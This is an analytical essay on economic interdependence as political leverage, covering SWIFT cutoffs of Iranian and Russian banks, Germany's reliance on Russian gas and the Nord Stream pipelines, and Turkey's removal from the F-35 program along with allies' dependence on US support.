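Iran's economic losses after its banks were disconnected in 2012, often cited as proof of how devastating a SWIFT cutoff can be, reflect the combined effect of several sanctions, and SWIFT's share could be large or small. Maria Shagina, in a 2021 commentary for the Carnegie Moscow Center, wrote that Iran lost almost half of its oil export revenue and 30 percent of its foreign trade after the disconnection. But the EU stopped buying Iranian oil in July 2012, and the United States was threatening foreign banks that dealt with Iran's central bank.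 Either measure would have cut oil revenue even if every Iranian bank had stayed connected.

The reconnection in 2016 is a rough test, because it restored access to the network while leaving many American restrictions in place. If the lack of messaging had been the main obstacle, international banks should have returned fairly quickly. Smaller ones did, but most of the large European banks stayed away. They feared American fines, such as the $8.9 billion the French bank BNP Paribas had agreed to pay in 2014 for violating sanctions on Sudan, Iran and Cuba. In April 2016, the governor of Iran's central bank complained that Iran had so far gained almost nothing from the agreement. Access to SWIFT was evidently not enough to restore normal banking, though it may still have been necessary.

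The Russian evidence is better, because the EU excluded some banks and left others connected. In *The Effects of Sanctions on Russian Banks in TARGET2 Transactions Data*, Drott, Goldbach and Nitsch (2024) tracked individual bank accounts using records from the eurozone's system for large payments. They found that the sanctions of 2014 and 2022 considerably reduced payments to and from the accounts of sanctioned Russian banks, and that exclusion from SWIFT had the largest effect of the measures they compared. Comparing banks is more convincing than comparing a country's total trade before and after sanctions, because a fall in the oil price or a general fear of dealing with Russia would affect connected and excluded banks alike.

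Even so, excluding a bank can hurt the country much less than it hurts the bank, because some payments move to other banks. Suppose two Russian banks each handle 100 foreign payments a day. After the first loses SWIFT, it handles only 20, but 50 of the lost payments move to the second. The excluded bank has lost 80 percent of its payments, while the country has lost 30 out of 200, or 15 percent. Comparing the two banks would exaggerate the country's loss even more, because the second has gained customers from the first.

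Something like this probably happened in 2022. Gazprombank and the Russian subsidiaries of some Western banks remained connected, so importers and exporters could move their payments to them. High energy prices also gave Russia a record trade surplus that year. In 2014, the former finance minister Alexei Kudrin had estimated that losing SWIFT could shrink the Russian economy by 5 percent. In 2022 it shrank by less than 2 percent, under far wider sanctions, though Kudrin's estimate assumed that the whole country would be cut off.

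Threats against third parties seem to have mattered again in a later episode. In December 2023, the United States announced that it might penalize foreign banks that handled payments for Russia's military industry. Banks in China and Turkey soon began delaying or refusing Russian payments, including some for ordinary goods. The EU had not ordered any new exclusions from SWIFT at that point, and the Chinese and Turkish banks could still exchange messages with many Russian banks, but many of them decided that dealing with Russian banks was too risky.

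These cases suggest that exclusion seriously harms individual banks but does less harm to a country that can reroute its payments. Russia also had its own messaging system, SPFS, and some access to China's CIPS, while European governments set up INSTEX to help trade with Iran continue. As the EU's list approaches the whole Russian banking sector, rerouting payments inside Russia becomes harder. The effect of losing SWIFT alone will also be harder to measure, because the banks now lose their connection and their European business partners at the same time.

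### The reform of 2025 and 2026

SWIFT's overseers had last revised their expectations in 2005, and they wanted some of those expectations to be legally binding in case persuasion failed. The Belgian Parliament approved Van den Heuvel's bill for this purpose on 24 April 2025. It applied to any messaging company based in Belgium that handles at least a billion financial messages a year; SWIFT handles about 11 times that many. Its requirements included holding enough liquid assets to cover six months of running costs and planning for a quick recovery from breakdowns.

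The law also made SWIFT replace its single board with two. A management board runs the company, and a supervisory board sets its strategy and oversees the managers. Independent directors, with no recent ties to SWIFT, must chair the committees on nominations, audit and risk. A separate Swift Council is to represent customers and shareholders.

SWIFT first planned a supervisory board of 12 members, but in June 2026 its shareholders approved one of 15, to take office in October if regulators agreed. SWIFT (2026) announced the new board on 8 October. Three of the 15 people named in SWIFT's *Supervisory Board* (2026) work for American banks (Citi, Bank of America and J.P. Morgan), two for British banks and two for French banks. Others come from Canada, Japan, India, the United Arab Emirates and the Hong Kong arm of the Bank of China, and one sits on the executive board of Germany's central bank.

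The power to order a cutoff still belongs to the EU's member governments acting together. The bill confined the National Bank of Belgium to protecting payment systems and the soundness of the financial system, so it is hard to see how the Bank could exclude a country's banks because of a war. The United States can also still make the threat that worked in 2018. That threat may be slightly more effective now, since employees of American banks make up a fifth of the board, whereas under the old rules the United States could propose at most two directors out of 25.

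The reform might matter more to a bank that SWIFT suspends without a European order. One of the international standards that the bill would make binding calls for access rules that are public, fair and based on risk. A suspended bank could argue that SWIFT had broken this standard. But SWIFT defended the 2018 suspension as a response to risk, so the standard might well support SWIFT.

The bill would also tie SWIFT more closely to its host state. It would require a company of this kind to take a Belgian legal form and to get the National Bank's permission for major strategic decisions, which could include transferring part of its business. The Bank could refuse if the change might seriously endanger international payments. In 2009, SWIFT limited American access to its data by moving it to Europe. If SWIFT's owners wanted to escape European sanctions in a similar way, they would probably have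 to ask the National Bank first.

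## German dependence on Russian gas and the Nord Stream pipelines

Before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, Germany bought about 55 percent of its natural gas from Russia. Gas met a little over a quarter of the country's energy needs, and Germany had no terminal for liquefied natural gas (LNG), which is chilled so that ships can carry it. German governments had long defended this trade as a source of peace. The case tests Angell's hope more directly than SWIFT does, because both buyer and seller stood to lose a great deal.

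### Change through trade

German politicians called their policy *Wandel durch Handel*, or change through trade. It grew out of a July 1963 speech in which Egon Bahr, an aide to the West Berlin mayor Willy Brandt, proposed "change through rapprochement". Bahr argued that isolation had not weakened the communist governments of Eastern Europe and that contact with the West might gradually loosen their rule. Brandt adopted the approach when he became chancellor in 1969. In February 1970, West German companies agreed to supply the Soviet Union with large steel pipes, German banks lent the money, and Moscow promised gas in return. The gas began to arrive in 1973.

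Defenders of the policy pointed out that Soviet gas kept flowing during the worst disputes of the late Cold War, including those over Afghanistan and nuclear missiles in Europe. Many also believed that trade and diplomacy had built the trust that allowed Germany to reunify peacefully in 1990. As late as February 2021, German President Frank-Walter Steinmeier called energy almost the last bridge between Russia and Europe.

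This history supports less than the defenders claimed. Reliable deliveries show that Moscow wanted Western currency, but not that trade had changed its aims, and the Soviet Union's economic decline probably contributed more to German reunification than the pipelines did. West Germany also aimed in the early 1980s to keep the Soviet share of its gas below about 30 percent. Later governments let the Russian share grow far beyond that, even though Russia cut off Ukraine's gas in 2006 and 2009 and annexed Crimea in 2014. *The Power of Substitution* (Moll, Schularick and Zachmann, 2023) cites a book that attributes the dependence to lobbying, naivety and corruption as well as policy.

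### Who owned the pipelines and who controlled the gas

Nord Stream 1 opened in 2011 and ran about 1,200 kilometers under the Baltic Sea, from the Russian coast near Vyborg to northeastern Germany. Gazprom, Russia's state-controlled gas company, held 51 percent of the Swiss company that owned the pipeline. The German companies Wintershall Dea and E.ON held 15.5 percent each, and Gasunie of the Netherlands and Engie of France held 9 percent each.

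The four European firms thus owned almost half of the pipeline, but Gazprom owned the gas, ran the compressor station that pushed it toward Germany, and had a legal monopoly on exporting Russian gas by pipeline. The European firms received part of the transport fees Gazprom paid and could vote on the pipeline company's affairs, but they could not have used their votes to make Gazprom supply gas, even with 90 percent of the shares.

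Gazprom had planned a similar consortium for Nord Stream 2, which would double the route's capacity. Poland's competition authority objected in 2016, and Gazprom became the sole owner. In 2017, five European firms (Engie, OMV, Shell, Uniper and Wintershall) agreed to lend it up to €950 million each, about half of the expected cost of €9.5 billion. They took on much of the financial risk but had no vote. Germany suspended its approval of the finished pipeline on February 22, 2022, two days before Russia invaded Ukraine, and Uniper wrote off almost €1 billion.

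### Gazprom's German storage in 2021

Gazprom also controlled several gas storage sites inside Germany, including Rehden, the country's largest, which it had taken over from a subsidiary of the chemical company BASF in 2015. German gas demand is about three times higher in winter than in summer, mainly because of heating, so companies fill underground storage during the warm months. In the summer of 2021, Gazprom left its sites almost empty. Russia also withheld almost 20 percent of its usual pipeline deliveries to Europe. The wholesale price of gas rose from less than €20 per megawatt-hour at the start of the year to nearly €150 in December.

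Gazprom maintained that it was meeting its contracts, and commentators offered technical and commercial explanations for the low storage. Moll and colleagues conclude that the company kept the sites empty on purpose, and that the innocent explanations kept politicians from treating the shortage as urgent. Low storage alone cannot prove a motive. But that autumn, Russian officials suggested that quick approval of Nord Stream 2 would bring more gas, which looks a lot like an attempt to use the shortage as leverage.

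Germany could respond because the gas storage sites were on its territory. In April 2022, the government put Gazprom's German subsidiary under the control of the national energy regulator, and a new law required storage operators to fill their sites before winter. Even with control of the Rehden site, the government had to find the gas that Gazprom had not stored there.

### The cutoff of 2022

At the end of March 2022, President Putin ordered foreign buyers to pay for gas in rubles, contrary to their contracts. Poland and Bulgaria refused, and Gazprom cut them off in April. Russia also stopped sending gas to Germany through the Yamal pipeline, which crosses Poland. It then reduced the flow through Nord Stream 1 in stages:

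| Date in 2022 | Flow (million cubic meters a day) | Share of capacity | Gazprom's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early June | About 167 | 100 percent | |
| June 16 | 67 | 40 percent | A turbine had not come back from repair in Canada |
| July 11 to 21 | 0 | 0 percent | Annual maintenance, after which the flow returned to 40 percent |
| July 27 | 33 | 20 percent | Another turbine needed maintenance |
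| August 31 | 0 | 0 percent | Three days of maintenance, then an oil leak |

The turbines drove the compressors at the Russian end of the pipeline. Siemens Energy, the German manufacturer, had sent one to Montreal for an overhaul, and Canadian sanctions prevented its return. Canada granted an exemption on July 9, and the turbine reached Germany later that month. Gazprom refused to accept it, saying the paperwork did not settle whether sanctions still applied. On August 3, Chancellor Olaf Scholz posed beside the turbine and said Russia only had to ask for it. His government said the turbine was a replacement meant for use from September, so its absence could not explain the reduction in gas deliveries in June. When Gazprom announced the oil leak on September 2, Siemens Energy replied that such leaks do not normally stop a turbine and that technicians can seal them on site.

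Sanctions did delay the turbine, so Russia's account of the first reduction had some basis. But Gazprom had spare capacity on the route through Ukraine and did not use it to make up the shortfall. Russia also offered to supply Germany through Nord Stream 2, so it evidently had gas to send. On September 5, Kremlin spokesman Dmitry Peskov blamed the halt on Western sanctions and indicated that full deliveries would depend on lifting them. European governments believed that Russia was using gas to weaken support for Ukraine, and this explanation fits the whole sequence of events much better than faulty turbines do. Russia could also try to divide European countries by cutting off some and making offers to others.

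### The explosions and the trial in Hamburg

On September 26, 2022, explosions near the Danish island of Bornholm ruptured both pipes of Nord Stream 1 and one of the two pipes of Nord Stream 2. The explosions did not interrupt deliveries, because Nord Stream 1 was already shut down and Nord Stream 2 had never entered service. But Russia could no longer offer to restart Nord Stream 1 in return for concessions. In October, Putin offered to supply gas through the surviving pipe of Nord Stream 2, and Germany declined.

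German prosecutors accuse Serhii Kuznietsov, a former Ukrainian army officer, of leading the attack. They allege that he and six accomplices traveled on false passports, hired a yacht in Rostock and attached explosives with timers to the pipelines (Ford, 2026, *Nord Stream blast ordered by Ukraine, say German prosecutors*). The prosecutors believe Ukrainian state authorities ordered the operation to stop the gas permanently and deprive Russia of money for the war. Kuznietsov denies involvement, and President Zelenskyy denies that Ukraine took part.

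Kuznietsov's lawyer first argued that he had immunity as a soldier attacking enemy infrastructure. According to DW's *Germany* (2026), Germany's highest criminal court rejected the claim in January 2026 because the pipelines were civilian and the rule he relied on does not cover covert action. Poland has refused to extradite a second suspect, and Prime Minister Donald Tusk said handing him over was not in Poland's interest.

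When the trial opened in Hamburg on October 14, 2026, the defense argued that Russia had used the pipelines as a "weapon" (*Trial defence says Russia used Nord Stream pipelines as 'weapon'*, 2026). The lawyers also asked the court to end the case because Ukrainian secrecy law prevented their client from speaking in his own defense. The court refused on October 27 (ABC News, *German court rejects bid to end Ukrainian ex-officer's trial over Nord Stream*, 2026). It has scheduled hearings until June 2027 but has not set a date for a verdict, according to *Следствие подвели* (Бойков and Костина, 2026) in the Russian daily Izvestia.

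If the prosecutors are right, the attack came from a state with no share in the pipelines. Ukraine earned fees for carrying Russian gas to Europe, and Nord Stream let that gas bypass the country. Joint ownership gave Russia and several European companies a shared investment to protect, but it gave Ukraine no reason to spare the pipelines.

### The German debate over an import stop

In the spring of 2022, before Russia cut off supplies, Germans argued over whether to stop buying Russian gas immediately. Bachmann, Baqaee and colleagues (2022), in *What if?*, estimated that losing Russian energy would reduce German GDP by 0.5 to 3 percent in the short run. They called this "substantial but manageable", and noted that GDP had fallen by 4.5 percent during the pandemic in 2020.

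Other forecasts were far worse. Studies funded by trade unions and business associations put the loss at 6 to 12 percent or slightly more. Germany's central bank, which had no such sponsor, expected about 5 percent. Michael Hüther, the head of an industry-funded institute, warned of up to three million more unemployed, and Martin Brudermüller, the head of BASF, asked whether Germans wanted to destroy their entire economy. Scholz said on television that it was irresponsible to rely on mathematical models that did not work, and his government kept buying Russian gas.

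The two sides disagreed mainly about how easily the economy could do without gas. If every producer needed a fixed amount of gas for each unit of output, a 20 percent cut in gas would reduce output by 20 percent, however little the gas cost. Moll and colleagues compare this with an economy where gas accounts for 1 percent of costs and can be replaced, but only with great difficulty. They assume an elasticity of substitution of 0.05, which means that if the relative price of gas doubles, producers use only about 3 percent less of it compared with other inputs. Even so, a 20 percent cut in gas lowers output by only 2.7 percent. If gas accounted for 2 percent of costs, the loss would be 4.5 percent.

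A second calculation uses the share of national spending that goes to gas. If gas is a severe bottleneck, a fall in supply will raise its price so much that this share rises sharply. The estimated loss is roughly the average of the share before and after the cut, multiplied by the logarithm of the fraction of supply that remains. If imports fall by 30 percent and the share rises from 1.2 to 4.8 percent, the average share is 3 percent. The natural logarithm of 0.7 is about −0.36, so the country loses about 1 percent of its spending. For the same cut to cause a 12 percent loss, the share would have to rise to about 66 percent.

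The industrialists could be right about their own factories but wrong about the country, because a glass furnace may run only on gas, while the company that buys the glass can import it instead. BASF itself reduced ammonia production at its main German site and brought in ammonia from elsewhere, including some from its own plant in the United States. By July 2022, it was telling investors that the site could keep running on half its maximum gas demand.

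Ministers consulted the companies that had bet most heavily on Russian gas. Moll and colleagues argue that these companies benefited from exaggerating Germany's dependence, because a frightened government was less likely to endanger their supply. If so, the shared commercial stake restrained Germany but did little to restrain Russia.

### How Germany replaced the gas

The Russian cutoff then tested these forecasts. Moll and Schularick had helped write the optimistic forecast, so they were assessing their own work in their 2023 review, but most of its figures come from public statistics. The review compares the period from July 2022 to March 2023 with the same months of 2019 to 2021.

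Germany lost Russian supplies equal to 41 percent of its previous consumption and put a further 10 percent into storage. Additional imports from other countries covered 33 percent. Almost half of these imports came from Norway, and most of the rest was LNG that arrived largely through Dutch, Belgian and French ports. Germany's first LNG terminal opened only in December.

Gas consumption fell by 20 percent, from 799 to 642 terawatt-hours. Industry used 26 percent less and households 17 percent less. Power stations saved almost no gas, partly because French nuclear reactors were out of service and a drought had reduced hydropower. Mild weather helped only slightly. For 2022 as a whole, the review attributes 18 of the 142 terawatt-hours that Germany saved to higher temperatures.

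German GDP grew by almost 2 percent in 2022, though it shrank by 0.4 percent in the last quarter. Energy-intensive industries such as chemicals cut production by nearly 20 percent, but output in the rest of industry fell only slightly, so the feared chain reaction did not occur. Gas rose from about 1 percent of national spending to about 4 percent, close to the share assumed in the calculation.

Those figures do not show what would have happened without a cutoff, and GDP misses some of the harm. German real wages fell more in 2022 than in any other year since records began in 1950, and the economy shrank in both 2023 and 2024, although it never came close to a 12 percent collapse. Russian gas was only one of the causes, so the longer-term cost is hard to estimate.

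The review also examines whether Germany could have stopped buying Russian gas on April 1, 2022. Germany imported about 100 terawatt-hours of it between April and August and still had about 160 terawatt-hours of gas in storage at the end of the following winter. Without the Russian gas, and with the same consumption and other imports, it would have had about 60, or a quarter of its storage capacity. An earlier embargo would probably have raised prices sooner, which would have encouraged people to save gas but done more economic damage. The calculation is good evidence that Germany would not have run out of gas, but weaker evidence that the economic damage would have been small.

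Replacing the gas was expensive. The European wholesale price passed €300 per megawatt-hour in late August 2022, about 15 times its level at the beginning of 2021. In September, the German government announced a fund of up to €200 billion to protect households and companies, though it had used less than half when the program ended in 2023. It also nationalized Uniper, the largest German importer of Russian gas, at a cost of about €13.5 billion, because the company had to buy replacement gas for much more than its customers' contracts required them to pay.

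The main relief scheme paid part of people's gas bills while preserving their incentive to use less. If a household normally used 10,000 kilowatt-hours a year and its price rose from 5 to 25 cents per kilowatt-hour, its annual bill rose from €500 to €2,500. The government paid the difference between 25 and 12 cents on 80 percent of the household's past use, or €1,040, regardless of how much it used now. A household that cut its use by 2,000 kilowatt-hours therefore lowered its bill by €500, compared with €240 under a simple price cap of 12 cents.

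### Deterrence, coercion and cost

The gas trade did not deter the invasion. One reason may be that Russia had less at stake than the size of the trade suggests, since oil earned it roughly three times as much as gas, and Europe had kept buying both after the annexation of Crimea. The Nord Stream pipelines may even have made an attack on Ukraine less risky, because Russia could supply its best customer without sending gas across Ukrainian territory. Trade might also have restrained a leader who cared more about prosperity, as Angell's argument requires. The war shows that a large and profitable trade may not be enough to deter an attack, though a single case cannot show that interdependence never does.

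Gas gave Russia more leverage over Germany before the cutoff than after it. In the spring of 2022, Germany opposed a gas embargo, European governments were slow to tell companies whether they could pay in rubles, and the EU left Gazprombank out of its early exclusions of Russian banks. Many observers also thought that fear of losing gas made Germany slower to arm Ukraine, though its postwar reluctance to export weapons and its fear of escalation could also explain the delay. Once the gas had stopped, Russia had much less left to threaten Germany with. In January 2023, Germany agreed to send Ukraine the Leopard 2 tanks it had previously withheld.

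Russia's losses came later than Germany's and have probably lasted longer. High prices brought Russia record export revenue in 2022, but Gazprom's pipeline exports to Europe then fell from a peak of more than 175 billion cubic meters a year to about 28 billion in 2023. That year the company reported its first annual loss in more than 20 years. The West Siberian fields that had supplied Europe had no pipeline to China. In Keohane and Nye's terms, Germany was highly sensitive to the cutoff but less vulnerable than its leaders feared, while Russia had trouble replacing its customers.

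Even while at war with Russia, Ukraine carried Russian gas to other European customers until the transit contract expired on January 1, 2025. Both governments earned money from the gas, and this shared interest kept the pipeline open for almost three years of war, but it did not stop the fighting around it.

### Compensation and the EU ban

Some customers won arbitration awards against Gazprom for breach of contract, but they could not force it to supply them. In June 2024, a tribunal awarded Uniper more than €13 billion for undelivered gas and allowed it to end contracts that would have run into the 2030s. Uniper said at the time that it did not know whether it would receive significant sums. The Austrian company OMV won €230 million that November. It could deduct the award from its payments for Russian gas, which it was still buying under another contract. Gazprom stopped those deliveries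 three days after OMV announced the award.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/261* (2026) is meant to end Russian gas imports permanently. According to European Pravda's *EU to begin phasing out Russian gas on 3 February* (2026), the regulation banned short-term contracts for LNG from April 25, 2026, and for pipeline gas from June 17. Bans on long-term contracts follow on January 1, 2027, for LNG and on September 30, 2027, for pipeline gas. A country whose storage is too low may extend the last deadline by a month. Existing long-term contracts have allowed imports to continue, and Euronews' *Russian gas imports rise despite EU phase-out* (2026) reported in July that imports had increased.

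Nord Stream 2's owner is suing to annul the EU's ban on Russian gas. It argues that the EU has in effect expropriated its pipeline without compensation, according to MarineLink's *Nord Stream 2 Challenges EU's Russian Gas Phase-Out in Court* (2026). Hungary and Slovakia, which still depend on Russian gas, have brought their own cases, which were still pending on November 11, according to ПРАЙМ's *Суд ЕС более полугода рассматривает иски против запрета газа из России* (2026). Both countries voted against the regulation, but the EU passed it as a trade and energy measure, which needs only a supermajority. They argue that it is really a sanction, which either of them could have blocked.

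## Turkey's removal from the F-35 program and partners' dependence on US software

The European companies that owned part of Nord Stream 1 could not make Gazprom deliver gas. The United States removed Turkey from the F-35 program in 2019, even though Turkey's position seemed stronger because its factories made parts for a fighter jet that the United States was buying for its own forces. The United States bought some of the jets intended for Turkey and found other suppliers fairly cheaply.

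The F-35 is a stealth fighter, with a shape and coating that make it hard for radar to detect. The American company Lockheed Martin builds it, and Pratt & Whitney, also American, supplies the engine.

### How the partnership works

The US Department of Defense started the program in 2001 and brought in eight allies to share the costs and secure export sales. According to the Congressional Research Service's *F-35 Lightning II* (2024), partners that contributed more money to development had more say over the design and more access to the technology. Britain, the only Level I partner, committed $2 billion, or about 8 percent of the estimated development cost. Italy contributed $1 billion and the Netherlands $800 million at Level II. Australia, Canada, Denmark, Norway and Turkey joined at Level III for $125 million to $175 million each.

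These levels do not apply to production. Partners divide the shared production costs according to how many jets each plans to buy. Many countries that buy American weapons demand a guaranteed amount of work for their own companies in return. The F-35 partners instead agreed that their companies would compete for contracts. The head of the program said in April 2019 that each partner's share of the work still roughly matched its purchases (Katz and Bertuca (2019), in *F-35 PEO*). Turkey, however, planned to buy 100 jets, about 3 percent of all those that governments intended to buy, while Newdick (2026), in *Turkey’s F-35 Comeback Bid Still Hinges On Getting Rid Of Russian S-400s*, puts its share of the industrial work at 6 to 7 percent.

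A partner country owns its jets and has some say in the program's plans, but the United States keeps most control. The Pentagon's Joint Program Office manages production and support. US export law determines which parts and data may leave the country, and Lockheed Martin and Pratt & Whitney hold much of the technical data that another company would need to maintain the aircraft.

### Turkey's removal and its cost

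Turkey joined the program in 2002. President Recep Tayyip Erdogan has said Turkey invested $1.4 billion, according to ABC News' *Trump says Turkey has agreed to remove Russian defense systems* (2026). That is far more than a Level III contribution, so it presumably includes payments toward the jets. Turkish companies made sections of the fuselage, landing gear, cockpit displays and engine components.

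In 2017, Turkey agreed to buy the S-400, a Russian air defense system, for a reported $2.5 billion. The first equipment arrived in July 2019, and the Pentagon removed Turkey from the F-35 program that month. American officials feared that if Turkey operated both systems, Russia could learn how the F-35 appears on the S-400's radar. Turkey replied that Washington had not offered it acceptable terms for the Patriot, the American alternative, and that it would keep the S-400 separate from NATO's networks. Turkey has repeatedly called its removal illegal and unilateral, according to the Turkish newspaper Daily Sabah.

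Turkey formally received its first F-35 at a ceremony in Texas in June 2018, but no jet ever reached Turkey. In July 2020, the Pentagon bought eight jets meant for Turkey, along with six others, for $861.7 million (Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Turkish F-35*). That December, the United States imposed sanctions that barred Turkey's defense procurement agency from receiving American export licenses.

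In April 2019, the program's managers predicted that if Turkey left, parts would run short within three months and 50 to 75 jets would arrive late over two years. At the planned rate of about 140 jets a year, that was 18 to 27 percent of production.

The Pentagon reduced the disruption by replacing Turkish suppliers gradually. It planned to stop placing new orders with them in March 2020 but allowed deliveries to continue through 2022. GAO's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter* (2021), a report by the US Congress's auditors, found that by December 2020 the program had identified new suppliers for all 1,005 Turkish parts. It had tested and approved the new suppliers for 95 percent of the airframe parts and 76 percent of the engine parts.

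The program estimated that setting up the new suppliers would cost $108 million, though it had not yet negotiated with them and did not know what the parts themselves would cost. In 2020, Turkey's procurement chief had warned that the cost could reach $600 million, close to the Pentagon's own first estimate. Even $600 million would be only about 0.1 percent of the $485 billion the United States expects to spend developing and buying its F-35s. A letter released by Sen. Lankford's office (2021) pointed out that $108 million was well within what Congress had already provided.

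In 2020, 65 of the 94 F-35s that Lockheed Martin had delivered by November were late. Officials blamed faulty fasteners, fuel tank damage, existing parts shortages and the pandemic, so it is hard to say how much Turkey's removal contributed.

### Why making parts gave Turkey little bargaining power

Turkey could have delayed other countries' jets the most by stopping deliveries of F-35 parts in the summer of 2019, when some parts had no other supplier. Its companies kept delivering, even though the program would no longer sell Turkey any jets. They had contracts to fulfill and other American customers to keep. The Turkish government also still hoped to rejoin the program, and stopping deliveries would probably have ended its chance of getting the jets.

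The American contractors also controlled the designs, so they could give a Turkish company's work to another factory and approve the result. Northrop Grumman already had a production line in California for the center fuselage, one of the largest Turkish components. Turkey, by contrast, had no second source for the F-35. In Keohane and Nye's terms, the program was sensitive to the loss of Turkish parts but not very vulnerable to it.

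The other partners had little reason to defend Turkey, since its removal brought them more business. Norway and the Netherlands took over engine maintenance that Turkey had expected to do, and Lockheed Martin and Pratt & Whitney received most of the parts contracts. Work on a shared product gives a member leverage only if the others cannot easily do that work themselves.

Britain would be harder to replace, because the British company BAE Systems makes the tail. But some British companies do their F-35 work in the United States. Rolls-Royce builds the vertical-landing version's lift system in Indianapolis, and Martin-Baker assembles ejection seats in Texas. In a dispute, the United States would have legal authority over those factories. Greg Bagwell, a former Royal Air Force officer, has called the dependence partly mutual, noting that BAE earned 42 percent of its revenue in the United States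 in 2023 and 26 percent in Britain. That American revenue probably also gives BAE a strong commercial reason to oppose a British confrontation with Washington.

### The talks on readmission

Turkey's removal protected the jet's secrets, because Turkey never operated an F-35 near its S-400s, but it did not make Turkey give up the missiles for at least seven years. Turkey ordered 20 Eurofighter Typhoons, sought new American F-16s and continued developing its own stealth fighter, Kaan. The United Arab Emirates also refused to give way when the Biden administration paused a $23 billion sale of 50 F-35s because of the country's contract with the Chinese company Huawei. The Emirates withdrew from the talks in December 2021.

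Turkey may be about to concede. At the NATO summit in Ankara in July 2026, President Trump said he would lift the sanctions and consider selling Turkey the F-35. On December 1, he said Turkey had agreed to "get rid of" the S-400s and would get the jets. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said the United States would first have to verify that the missiles had gone to another country. His Turkish counterpart, Yaşar Güler, told journalists Turkey was ready to give up ownership of the missiles and wanted to settle the matter before 2027.

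Turkey has not announced who will receive its S-400s. Xinhua's *Trump pledges F-35 sales to Türkiye after Ankara gives up S-400 system* (2026), citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reports that Turkey has been discussing a transfer to the United Arab Emirates since July. Greece's defense minister said his Saudi counterpart had dismissed the idea of Saudi Arabia taking them.

Trump cannot decide alone whether Turkey gets F-35s. *Trump says Turkey agreed to get rid of Russian S-400 defenses* (Holland and Pamuk, 2026) explains that a 2019 law bars Turkey from buying the jets or rejoining the program while it has the S-400. The administration must certify to Congress that Turkey has met the conditions, then wait before transferring any jets. The State Department told Newdick in December that its position on Turkey's eligibility had not changed. Eighteen Democratic members of Congress opposed readmission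 in July, and Al-Monitor's *Will Democrats block Trump’s push to deliver Turkey F-35s, lift sanctions?* (2026) describes Democratic control of Congress as a further complication. Israeli Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu also objects to the sale.

According to Hürriyet Daily News' *Trump says US will supply F-35 jets to Türkiye*, Güler told Hegseth that Turkey wanted to rejoin the F-35 program, rather than only buy aircraft, and receive its original 100 jets on the original terms. Its work making parts for the F-35 would be harder to recover, since other companies have been making those parts for years.

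### What a partner needs after delivery

Turkey lost its jets before they left the United States. A country that already has F-35s would keep them after a cutoff but lose the support they need. No country has yet lost support for F-35s in service, so the timings below are rough estimates.

| What the jet needs | Main supplier | When its absence would matter |
|---|---|---|
| Spare parts and repairs | An international stock managed by the Joint Program Office and its contractors | Within days for scarce parts, and within months for much of the fleet |
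| Mission data files | A US Air Force center in the United States | Within weeks in a war, but more slowly in peacetime |
| Logistics system | Lockheed Martin and the Joint Program Office | Within about a month |
| Munitions | Mostly American companies | In a war, when stocks run out |
| Software updates | Lockheed Martin | Over several years |

Spare parts are probably the most serious problem. Many of the jet's electronic units are sealed, and their owners must send them to approved facilities for repair. Even with full support, the share of time an F-35 could perform at least one of its missions fell from 67 percent in fiscal year 2021 to 44 percent in fiscal year 2025, according to GAO, which named a lack of spare parts among the problems.

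An air force could take parts from grounded jets to keep the same number flying for months after a cutoff, but that number could then fall quickly. Suppose, as an invented example, that it has 40 jets, 18 of which can fly, and that two of those 18 need a replacement part each week. If each of the 22 grounded jets can supply one suitable part, 18 jets stay available for 11 weeks. The number then falls by two a week, and none can fly after 20 weeks.

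The mission data files describe enemy radars and missiles, so that the jet can recognize them and help the pilot plan a route that avoids detection. If an enemy changed its radars after the last update, the jet might not recognize them. A US Air Force unit prepares and tests the files for many foreign users, who pay for the work but are not allowed to run independent tests outside the continental United States. Britain had paid more into the program than any other partner. It asked for its own laboratory to reprogram the files, but the United States refused in 2009, according to the journalist Bill Sweetman.

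Air forces load these files through the logistics system, called ALIS, which the program is replacing with ODIN. The system also tracks maintenance and orders parts. Program officials have said that a jet can fly for about 30 days without connecting to it. After that, mechanics would have to keep records and plan repairs by other means. After a mission, the system also carries information back, including intelligence the jet has collected. This creates a possible panopticon effect, and several countries have built firewalls to keep some of their data private.

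Munitions matter less in peacetime, but a country in a long war would need new supplies. Britain can arm its F-35s with some of its own missiles and bombs, though adding a new weapon usually requires changing the jet's software. Without software updates, a jet could still fly with its existing functions, but its faults would go uncorrected and it couldn't use newer weapons. Control over updates may also matter for AI models.

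### The dispute over a "kill switch"

In March 2025, the United States suspended military aid and intelligence for Ukraine. European newspapers then asked whether Washington could disable an ally's F-35s remotely. General Frederik Vansina, the head of Belgium's armed forces, said he had no indication that this was possible. Switzerland's defense ministry said that nobody could block the jets from outside and that the country needed no permission to use them in its own defense. The F-35 Joint Program Office said on March 18 that "there is no kill switch" in the aircraft.

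No public evidence contradicts these denials. But *You Don’t Need A Kill Switch To Hobble Exported F-35s*, an article on the defense news site TWZ, argues that the United States could achieve much the same result by withholding support. When TWZ asked the program office about its powers and procedures for disconnecting a country, the office replied that "well-established agreements" gave every operator what it needed. It did not say what would happen if Washington stopped honoring those agreements.

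The Swiss statement is compatible with this argument. A Swiss pilot could take off without American consent on the first day of a war, but the air force could struggle to keep its jets flying months later. The ministry acknowledged that complete independence from foreign manufacturers was unrealistic.

In February 2026, the Dutch state secretary for defense, Gijs Tuinman, suggested that users could "jailbreak" an F-35 as they would an iPhone, modifying its software without the manufacturer's permission. Even if this is technically possible, jailbreaking would not provide spare parts or up-to-date information about enemy radars.

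Withholding support would hurt the United States too. Foreign orders make up about 27 percent of planned F-35 production and lower the price American forces pay for each jet. In March 2025, Gizmodo's *The Pentagon Denies the F-35 Has a Kill Switch* reported that Canada and Portugal were reconsidering their plans to buy the aircraft, although neither had mentioned a kill switch. Cutting off one ally would probably frighten many others. That risk gives Washington a good reason for restraint, but it protects future customers better than existing ones, who have already paid and cannot switch quickly. Justin Bronk, an airpower researcher in London, estimated that Britain would need a decade and vast investment to build a credible force without the F-35.

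Bronk also thinks critics have focused too narrowly on the jet. A European country that also relies on the United States for targeting information, long-range communications and munitions could not fight alone, even with an independent supply of F-35 mission data.

### Israel's exception

Israel negotiated much more independence than the partners did. According to TWZ, it was the only operator allowed to fly its jets outside the logistics system, install its own software and do major maintenance entirely by itself. Israel, which received its first F-35 in 2016 and has ordered 75, added its own software layer on top of the jet's operating system, along with Israeli electronic warfare equipment and weapons.

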